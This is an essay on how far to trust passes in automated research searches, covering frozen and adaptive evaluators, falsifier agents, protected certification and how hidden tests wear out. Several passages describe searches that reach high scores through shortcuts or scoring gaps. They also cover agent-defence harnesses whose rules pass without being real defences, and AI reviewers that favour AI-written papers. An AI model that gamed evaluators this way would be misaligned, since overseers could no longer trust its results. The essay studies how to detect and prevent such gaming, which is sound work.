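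John Maynard Keynes thought that the special value of prediction was imaginary, because a theory makes the evidence just as probable no matter who proposed the theory or when. If he was right, a formula that passes a test has the same support whether a search tuned it to the test or someone wrote it down in advance.

The philosopher Patrick Maher gave a well-known example for the opposing view. One person writes down the results of 99 coin tosses in advance and gets every one right. Another writes down the same list after watching the tosses. Both then predict the hundredth toss, and nearly everybody would trust the first person's prediction more. Although the lists are identical, only the first is strong evidence of a reliable method, because anyone can copy down results they have already seen.

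Keynes's argument is sound for a hypothesis that people can judge on its own merits. "A number is divisible by 3 if its digits add up to a multiple of 3" is equally well supported whether a mathematician or a blind search produced it, because anyone can prove it. More often, people know only that a search has produced something that passes. If the candidate lacks the mechanism, the chance of a pass depends on the search. A pass is very unlikely for a guess and certain for the toy loop. The search's history is therefore evidence about the features of the candidate that nobody has been able to examine.

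Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober drew a similar distinction in 2004. They argued that accommodation risks overfitting, so a successful prediction is better evidence than accommodation when nobody knows how the theorist guarded against that risk. The advantage can disappear if people know the theorist did guard against it, for instance by penalising complicated formulas. The history of the search should therefore matter most for candidates that are hard to interpret, such as a neural network with millions of parameters, and least for a short formula whose meaning is clear. A clear formula can still be wrong, as Chauhan's linear drag law was.

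### A perfect score and a counterexample

Bérczi's search for ranking functions combined prediction, accommodation and exact checking. The function gave every stage of the geometric process a rank of five whole numbers, which should decrease as the process continues. The first number that differs between two ranks determines which is lower. Bérczi required the best rank so far to improve at least once in every five steps and simulated up to 30 steps for each test case.

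He had tried to make the 71 cases difficult by adding cases designed to break any function that passed too easily. After 24 hours, AlphaEvolve nevertheless found a function with no violations. Then OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found a counterexample outside the list, an equation with the same number of variables but a term of much higher degree. In its simulation, the best rank stopped improving. The third and fourth numbers later improved, but the second, which takes priority over them, had gone up from 915 to 999.

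The next search started from the old function, with the counterexample among its 100 cases. In about four hours, AlphaEvolve found a function with no violations on any of them. Unlike the earlier perfect score, this one includes a case that had refuted the previous winner. But the search had that case to work with, so the new function's success on it is accommodation. The function would pass a more severe test if a determined attempt to find a new counterexample failed.

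Bérczi rightly presents the result as a conjecture and stresses that only a finite amount of computation supports it. Even if the 100 cases had been a random sample that the search had never seen, a perfect score would be compatible with failure in up to 3 per cent of all cases, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That might be good enough for an engineering tool, but a proof that the process always ends must cover every case.

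The same simulator is much more reliable when it returns a failure. Anyone can rerun the counterexample and see that the rank stalls, which shows that the function is not a general solution within that simulated process. A frozen list of examples can therefore refute a claim about infinitely many cases, but passing every example can't prove it.

The table lists the conditions that most affect how far to trust a pass:

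| | Lower risk of an empty pass | Higher risk of an empty pass |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator checks | Everything the task requires | A sample of cases, or a proxy |
| How the search uses scores | It accepts or rejects candidates drawn in advance | It builds new candidates from high-scoring ones |
| The easiest way to a high score | Through the mechanism | Through a shortcut or a scoring gap |
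| What people know about the search | All attempts, including failures | Only the successes |
| The candidate | Short, with a meaning people can check | Too large or obscure to interpret |
| Evidence before acceptance | A severe test that the search never saw | Only the score that guided the search |
| What people claim | Success in the tested range | Success in every possible case |

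## Evaluators that change and tests kept out of the search

People who can't write a complete evaluator have two main ways to make a pass better evidence that a candidate uses the intended mechanism. They can change the test during the search, so that shortcuts stop working soon after the search finds them. They can also keep the search's scoring unchanged and judge the final candidate on evidence that wasn't used in the search.

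### DASES step by step

DASES, the system that Li and colleagues built to replace the frozen exam, changes the test. Automated falsification was not new. In *AIGS* (2024), a dedicated agent took a claimed discovery, removed the factor supposedly responsible and checked whether the claim held up. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) also gave agents the job of falsifying hypotheses. In DASES, a falsifier builds new test data against each candidate, and the results go back into the search:

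1. Before the search, people write a contract. It states the intended mechanism, the one part of the system that may change, the rules for a valid test and the largest permitted error on each kind of test.
2. The *Innovator* proposes a new version of the editable part and trains the system with it.
3. The *Abyss Falsifier* looks for weaknesses in the training data and the candidate, then writes code that generates a suite of test images aimed at them.
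4. If the candidate exceeds a permitted error, the *Mechanistic Causal Extractor* diagnoses the failure and recommends the smallest correction to the editable part. The Innovator tries again, and the new suite stays in the test.
5. If the Falsifier uses up its budget without finding a valid suite that breaks the contract, DASES accepts the candidate.

The editable part of the experiment was the loss function, the formula that measures how wrong a network's answers are during training. Everything else stayed the same, including the network, the training schedule and the random seeds.

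Every test image had to keep the rule that the shape in the foreground determines the label. Without this constraint, the Falsifier could defeat any classifier with a blank image, which would reveal nothing about what the classifier had learned. The contract covered four kinds of test:

- *Counterfactual* suites keep the shapes but swap or neutralise the backgrounds.
- *Invariance* suites change how a shape looks without changing its class, for instance by drawing only its outline, and check that the classifier's answer stays the same.
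- *Tail* suites measure the error on the group of images that the classifier finds hardest.
- *Compositional* suites combine several difficulties in one image, such as a swapped background, a broken outline and a position at the edge.

The *max-min* objective is to find the candidate *h* with the highest minimum score *S*(*h*, *e*) across all valid tests *e*. In the cows and camels example, the ground detector's lowest score is 5 per cent and the shape detector's is 90 per cent, so the max-min objective favours the shape detector.

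Nobody can compute the minimum over every valid test, so DASES uses the lowest score the Falsifier finds. A weak Falsifier therefore makes every candidate look more robust than it is.

### Shapes, backgrounds and a new loss

The task was to sort images into circles, squares, triangles and polygons with at least five sides. In both the training and the validation images, the background was usually a shortcut to the class. The table gives each loss's accuracy on the validation images and on the growing test, before and after the Falsifier added a suite:

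| Loss function | Validation | Test before | Test after | What the Falsifier added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early custom loss | 78.9% | 17.2% | 15.1% | Neutral backgrounds |
| A loss that penalises shortcuts | 84.6% | 23.9% | 20.7% | Harder background swaps |
| Cross-entropy | 94.2% | 43.8% | 31.6% | Changes to outline, contrast and size |
| Cross-entropy with L2 | 94.6% | 46.3% | 36.5% | Combined difficulties |
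| FNG-CE | 93.8% | 54.4% | 54.3% | Remaining edge cases |

Cross-entropy is the standard loss for classification, and L2 adds a penalty for large weights. Cross-entropy with L2 scored 94.6 per cent on the validation images, so an evaluator that used only those images would have selected it. DASES rejected it and accepted FNG-CE, which scored 0.8 points lower on validation but much higher on the Falsifier's suites.

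FNG-CE adds three penalties to cross-entropy. They apply to the network's *features*, the list of numbers *f* that it computes for an image just before the final layer, and to the weights *W* of that layer:

cross-entropy + λ₁ × average of (‖*f*‖ − *c*)² + λ₂ × ‖covariance of *f* − *I*‖² + λ₃ × ‖*W*‖²

The first penalty keeps the length of the feature vector near a constant *c*, so the network can't become more confident just by making its features larger. The second pushes the features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance (*I* is the identity matrix), which discourages redundant features. The third is an L2 penalty on the final layer.

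Li and colleagues then trained standard image networks with the new loss on seven public data sets. FNG-CE beat plain cross-entropy in all 13 comparisons, by 0.11 to 3.72 percentage points. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 70.73 to 71.56 per cent. Cross-entropy with L2, which static validation had selected, did worse than plain cross-entropy in 12 of the 13 comparisons and scored 68.24 per cent on ImageNet.

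### How much the DASES results prove

The table of stages may not contain measurements. Its caption, in the version of 30 March 2026, calls the trajectory "predicted", although the text discusses the figures as results. The first candidate's score of 14.5 per cent on the initial test is also hard to explain, since it scored 76.6 per cent on validation. The table's notes describe the initial test as a hold-out with the same shortcut, so the two scores should be similar, and random guessing among four equally common classes would get 25 per cent. Until Li and colleagues clarify this, it is safer to treat the falls in accuracy as an illustration of the method.

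Even if the figures are measurements, FNG-CE gets 45.7 per cent of the final test images wrong. The rules for the hardest suites required the shape to remain recognisable to a person, so a classifier with the intended mechanism ought to do far better. The contract presumably allowed high error rates. Passing such a contract means a candidate depends less on the shortcut than its rivals do, which is a much weaker result than recovering the intended mechanism.

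The experiment also lacks a comparison to show whether changing the test matters. FNG-CE was the eighteenth proposal, but Li and colleagues did not run a search with 18 proposals against the validation images alone, or one with all the final suites in place from the start. If the search with all the suites had also found FNG-CE, the harder tests would explain the result, and introducing them one by one would have been unnecessary.

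The paper cites a "Table X", evidently a placeholder, for tests of FNG-CE's separate components. That table is missing, but the table of stages includes some of the same information. Cross-entropy scored 47.6 per cent with the length penalty alone, 46.7 with the covariance penalty alone and 51.4 with both, compared with 54.4 for the full formula.

On the public data sets, FNG-CE probably helps a little under these training settings, but whether it would help with better training is unknown. It won all 13 comparisons, which would happen once in 8,192 times if each were an independent fair coin toss. But the comparisons share data sets and methods, so they are not independent, and each used a single fixed random seed. Twelve of the gains are below one point. The comparison with L2 is also less direct than it looks, because L2 penalises every weight in the network and FNG-CE penalises only those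 in the final layer.

A gain on ordinary photographs doesn't show that the networks rely more on shape either, because backgrounds can help there too. Photographs with swapped backgrounds would have been a more relevant test.

*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) provides better-controlled evidence for criticising candidates during a search. It describes a search for harnesses that protect AI agents against attacks. A rule tied to a particular file name can pass every search task that uses the name without being a real defence, so the search includes a "Criticizer" to guard against such rules. Three searches without the Criticizer selected harnesses that did at least as well on the search tasks, but their scores on held-out tasks were 19.5 points lower on average and 31 points lower in one case.

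### Guidance and certification

He and colleagues use an imperfect score to guide the search, but not to decide what counts as a discovery. Their approach is modeled on *fuzz testing*, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on huge numbers of altered inputs to find bugs. Most inputs reveal no bug, so modern fuzzers also record *coverage*, meaning which parts of the code an input has reached, and make new inputs from the inputs that reached new code. Coverage guides the search, but a separate check, such as whether the software crashed, determines whether an input has revealed a bug.

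In automated research, the counterpart of coverage is a *guidance signal*, which helps direct the search. It should be easy enough to compute for every candidate, correlate with real progress and be hard to inflate. *Certification* then uses protected evidence, such as a hidden test, a replication or a laboratory experiment. A search may still exploit the guidance signal and waste its budget, but certification keeps the inflated score from being reported as a discovery. Coverage is an imperfect guide in fuzzing too. It correlates with finding bugs, but the fuzzer with the most coverage doesn't necessarily find the most bugs.

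He and colleagues replayed 31 archived runs from DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark of simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, and found two patterns of failure. Some agents submitted a law that didn't fit their own data, in one case missing it by 3.7 times the noise level. Others submitted a wrong law that fitted everything they had seen, because they had tried only mild conditions in which it agrees with the right one.

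They then added two readings to an agent's loop. *Surprise* is the current law's error on the data so far, relative to the noise. The *envelope* is the range of values the agent has tried for each experimental setting. The agent had to acknowledge both readings in a sentence before its next step. When the same readings were at the top of the prompt instead, the agent went an entire run without mentioning them.

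In a world with three hidden species of particle, He and colleagues compared a run with these readings and a run without them. Each run fitted twelve laws in succession. Without the readings, the error stayed at least 20 times above the noise floor, the level a correct law would reach. The final law predicted the test paths well enough to pass, but its explanation scored 0.4, below the 0.75 needed to pass. With the readings, the agent detected in the fourth round that its error was far above the noise, so it tested whether the species differed in how strongly they produced and felt the force. The error fell to about twice the noise floor. The final law gave the species' strengths in the ratio 1 : 3 : −2, its explanation scored 1.0, and its error on the test paths was 90 times smaller.

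This is an existence proof and not an evaluation, as He and colleagues say. Wiemann and colleagues found that runs of one model can differ widely under the same instructions, so we can't separate the effect of the readings from luck with a single pair of runs.

The example also tests only the guidance, not what protection adds, because both runs had a protected verdict. He and colleagues predict that, for the same set of candidates, protected certification will produce fewer false discoveries than reporting the score the search optimised. They propose a controlled test of this but have not run it.

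### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

An evaluator can also stay frozen for a while and then change. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which AI agents edit their own code and the evaluators improve along with them. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change helps. The Red Queen hypothesis, from evolutionary biology, is that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

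The search runs in periods called *epochs*:

1. During an epoch, one evaluator, such as an AI code reviewer, stays the same and grades every candidate.
2. Meanwhile, the search develops rival evaluators and scores them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For code reviewers, these are changes to software that were either accepted or rejected in public projects.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it has a higher score on the anchor.
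4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and grades old candidates again when it needs them.

The anchor score is a cautious estimate of an evaluator's success rate, set at the 5th percentile of the rates that are plausible given its record so far. An evaluator that was right on 80 out of 100 examples gets about 0.73, while one that was right on 9 out of 10 gets about 0.64. An evaluator is therefore unlikely to displace one with a long, good record just by being lucky on a few examples.

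Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a similar search whose evaluators stayed frozen. The figures are for the best agents that each search found, on tasks kept out of the search:

| Task | Frozen evaluators | Changing evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, short programming tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Writing papers, share accepted by AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
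| Writing proofs, average mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The two programming results are the most trustworthy because they come from running the benchmarks' own tests on the final programs, but their size is uncertain. All the DeepSWE percentages for the evolved agents are multiples of 1/28, so the held-out set may have contained only 28 tasks, which would make the gap two tasks.

The proof result depends on which graders are included. One of the three AI graders on the panel came from the new system itself. Without that grader, the new prover averaged 4.03, still above the 3.60 of the search with frozen evaluators but about level with the 4.08 of an existing hand-designed prover. The hand-designed prover also earned full marks more often, on 55 per cent of proofs compared with 48 per cent for the new prover.

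Only AI reviewers judged the papers, so the higher acceptance rate may partly reflect writing that appeals to them. Iacob and colleagues had good reason to worry about this, since the best reviewer from the search with frozen evaluators accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this, they collected the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and agreed with the known decisions 80 per cent of the time, though it was less accurate overall than the one from the frozen search.

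The evaluator can also be an obstacle course instead of a model. In a fifth experiment, agents designed the reward for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the system added a growing obstacle to the robot's path at each epoch. The held-out task was jumping. All five searches with the changing course produced a robot that jumped, compared with three out of five with the original course. If the two methods were equally good, both failures would still have fallen in the original-course group 22 per cent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that changing the course helps.

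### Experiments that separate rival explanations

DASES needs people to state the intended mechanism in advance, which they cannot do when looking for an unknown law. They can still compare rival explanations by finding an experiment for which those explanations predict different results.

Suppose a chemical reaction speeds up as the concentration *x* increases, but by less and less. The formulas *x*/(1 + *x*) and 0.75 × (1 − 3^(−*x*)) both behave like this. They agree exactly at concentrations of 1 and 2, and differ by less than 0.02 anywhere between 0.5 and 2. If the measurements are noisy, hundreds of them in that range may not show which formula is right. At a concentration of 10, the formulas give 0.91 and 0.75, so one measurement there could be enough.

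Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) build a system called SCOPE around this idea in *Beyond Equation Search*. Several AI "scientists" work in parallel, each with its own conjecture. A conjecture consists of an explanation, the variables involved, testable predictions and families of equations that would fit. Each scientist searches for good equations, looks for a question that its best equations leave open, and designs an experiment to answer it. Before running the experiment, it must state the expected outcome and the result that would count against the conjecture. A program then applies those criteria and marks each prediction as supported, refuted or inconclusive.

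Every two rounds, the scientists compare their evidence and vote on the most convincing line of research. A unanimous vote ends the search. Otherwise, each scientist takes a question from the others' work and continues, for up to ten rounds.

Hu and colleagues tested SCOPE on ClosureBench, their set of 60 problems in which a known physical model is missing one formula, such as the formula for how fast heat passes between two substances. A method can set only the starting and boundary conditions, and a physics simulator then computes the temperatures and speeds at which readings are taken. Every method starts with 1,000 observations and may receive 3,000 more, either from conditions drawn at random beforehand or from up to 30 simulations it chooses.

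With the language model Qwen3.6-35B, the shares of final equations that were accurate to within 1 per cent were as follows:

| Method | Extra data | Conditions like those in the data | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-Scientist | Random | 26.1% | 18.9% |
| ReAct | Own choice | 26.7% | 19.4% |
| Reflexion-Exp | Own choice | 30.6% | 17.8% |
| SCOPE | Own choice | 41.7% | 25.0% |

ReAct, which chooses its experiments one step at a time, did barely better than SR-Scientist did with random data. Being able to choose experiments apparently helped little without a good method for choosing them.

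To test whether rival conjectures matter, Hu and colleagues ran a version of SCOPE that had the same budget but copied one conjecture to all the scientists in every round. It reached 33.9 per cent on familiar conditions, 7.8 points below the full system, a difference of 14 of the 180 runs. The gap was only 1.1 points before any experiments, which fits the idea that different conjectures lead to more useful data, but a single comparison using one language model is weak evidence.

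The reports were weaker than the equations. The evidence SCOPE had collected fully supported only 57 to 68 per cent of the checkable statements, depending on the language model. SCOPE scored between 0.37 and 0.47 out of 1 for identifying properties of the hidden formula, such as how the variables interact.

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses experiments by disagreement more directly. Its agent keeps several causal models of a system, picks the intervention on which their predictions differ most, and records each prediction before seeing the result. A revised model must fit every experiment so far. On DiscoverPhysics, the method raised GPT-5.5's single-attempt pass rate from 7.3 to 56.4 per cent and its average explanation score from 0.52 to 0.75. The starting pass rate is well below the 21.7 per cent that Wiemann and colleagues measured for the same model. The percentages are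 consistent with five attempts at each of 11 worlds, which would be half the benchmark, so the two studies probably used different sets of worlds.

Recording predictions in advance can also help when the evaluator never changes. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for ways to steer a simulated four-legged robot among obstacles. The evaluator always ran 100 trials at each of six obstacle densities. Before each experiment, an agent had to record a prediction and the result that would refute it, and nobody could edit the record later. The system refuted about three quarters of its own hypotheses, both with and without a model of the researcher's preferences to consult. A loop that only tried to improve its best score would probably not have recorded so many failures. But both versions used the fixed records, so comparing them doesn't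 show that the records made the difference. The evidence for that is an earlier loop without them, which had drifted towards small refinements of its best result.

### Comparing scores from different tests

Once the test changes, a later score may be lower because the candidate is worse or because the test is harder. In the DASES table, cross-entropy's 43.8 per cent and the 36.5 per cent for cross-entropy with L2 come from different sets of images, so they can't be compared. *CART* (2026), which uses one language model to keep attacking another and a third to judge the answers, describes the difficulty as adaptive evaluation that "couples generation and measurement". A different attacker or judge can lead to different failures, which makes failure rates hard to compare. The individual failures still count as failures, since six other models agreed with the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts 98.9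 per cent of the time.

The obvious solution is to keep every test and grade the old candidates again whenever the evaluator changes. This need not take too much computing. Iacob and colleagues show that if the evaluator changes after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, regrading everything at each change adds at most twice the original number of evaluations. In a search with 1,000 evaluations, that is at most 2,000 more, compared with about 500,000 for regrading everything after every evaluation.

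Even then, the comparison may be unfair, because the Falsifier aimed most of its suites at the weaknesses of earlier losses and only the last one at FNG-CE. A candidate that has faced several tests designed to defeat it will tend to look worse than an equally good one that has faced only one such test. A fair comparison needs a test designed without either candidate in mind. Iacob and colleagues accept this for paper writing and proof writing, where no anchor exists. They name a best agent only for each epoch and compare those agents afterwards using fixed judges.

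Adaptive tests are therefore useful for finding faults but poorly suited to ranking. Rankings should come from a separate, fixed test kept outside the search.

### A frozen evaluator one level up

Another objection is that something always stays frozen. In DASES, the contract, the rules for valid tests, and any limits on the images the Falsifier can generate stay fixed. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the anchor does. A strong enough search could learn to exploit these fixed parts instead. For example, if the Falsifier can change backgrounds but not sizes, a classifier that relies on size will survive any number of rounds.

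This is correct, but the frozen part can be closer to the real task than a frozen data set is. The rule "the label depends only on the shape" applies to every possible image, not just those in a validation set. A search that learns one test set perfectly still has to pass the next set that the Falsifier generates from the same rule. The anchor offers less protection against learning the test set because it is an ordinary list of examples, so Iacob and colleagues keep separate test examples that they don't use to choose evaluators.

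The more serious limitation is that somebody had to know the rule. In the image experiment, the designers knew that shape was the true cause because they had written the program that drew the pictures. For an unknown law of nature, nobody can generate a counterexample with a guaranteed label. SCOPE and EvoSCM avoid this problem by taking the answer from an experiment, so they need only rival explanations that predict different results. But the true explanation may not be one of them, in which case the experiments select the best of several wrong explanations.

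### Who decides which tests are valid

If the rules for a valid test are too strict, the falsifier can't expose the candidate's weaknesses, and if they are too loose, it will reject good candidates. Suppose one suite in 20 is invalid in a way that makes even a perfect candidate fail. The chance that the perfect candidate survives 20 suites is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Running more suites lowers that chance further, so the check on validity has to be much more reliable than the candidates.

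Having another agent check the tests helps, but an agent told to find faults rarely stops finding them. *AlphaLab* (2026) therefore limits the number of review rounds. One agent builds the evaluator before the research starts, a second checks it for errors such as leaked data, and a third tests it. Five to ten rounds resolved all the substantive problems, and the remaining complaints were about style or trivial points.

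Validity is harder to judge in some fields than in others. In Bérczi's search for ranking functions, anyone could rerun the counterexample and confirm that the function failed. In the image task, someone has to judge whether a blurred, half-hidden pentagon is still recognisable, and people will disagree about some of the pictures. In borderline cases, a person should look at the failing examples before rejecting a candidate, just as people look at the winning examples before accepting one.

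### How protected tests wear out

A protected test stays protected only while its results don't affect the search. In one diagram of the design by He and colleagues, the search receives the final verdict only as a pass or fail, not as a score. Even a pass or fail reveals a little about the test, and the same kind of counting that Blum and Hardt used for the Ladder can bound how much.

Suppose a test has 10,000 examples. The measured accuracy of a single candidate is then within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy, with 95 per cent confidence. If the search submits ten candidates and receives a pass or a fail after each, every result can lead to one of two next candidates, so the search could submit at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different candidates. The bound that covers all of them is 2.3 points. With 100 submissions, it is 6.0 points, which is too wide for most purposes.

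If the search stops at the first pass, the test stays reliable for many more submissions. Every earlier verdict must have been a fail, so only one sequence of candidates is possible. A hundred submissions then weaken the test no more than a hundred candidates chosen in advance, and the bound is 2.0 points.

These limits are for the worst possible search, and an ordinary one would probably do less damage, as the Kaggle competitions suggest. They also cover only candidates that pass by chance, not those that pass by using a shortcut that the protected examples share with the training data. A laboratory that can run only one protected experiment should therefore wait until it has settled on a candidate, then test it under conditions where the likely shortcut would fail.
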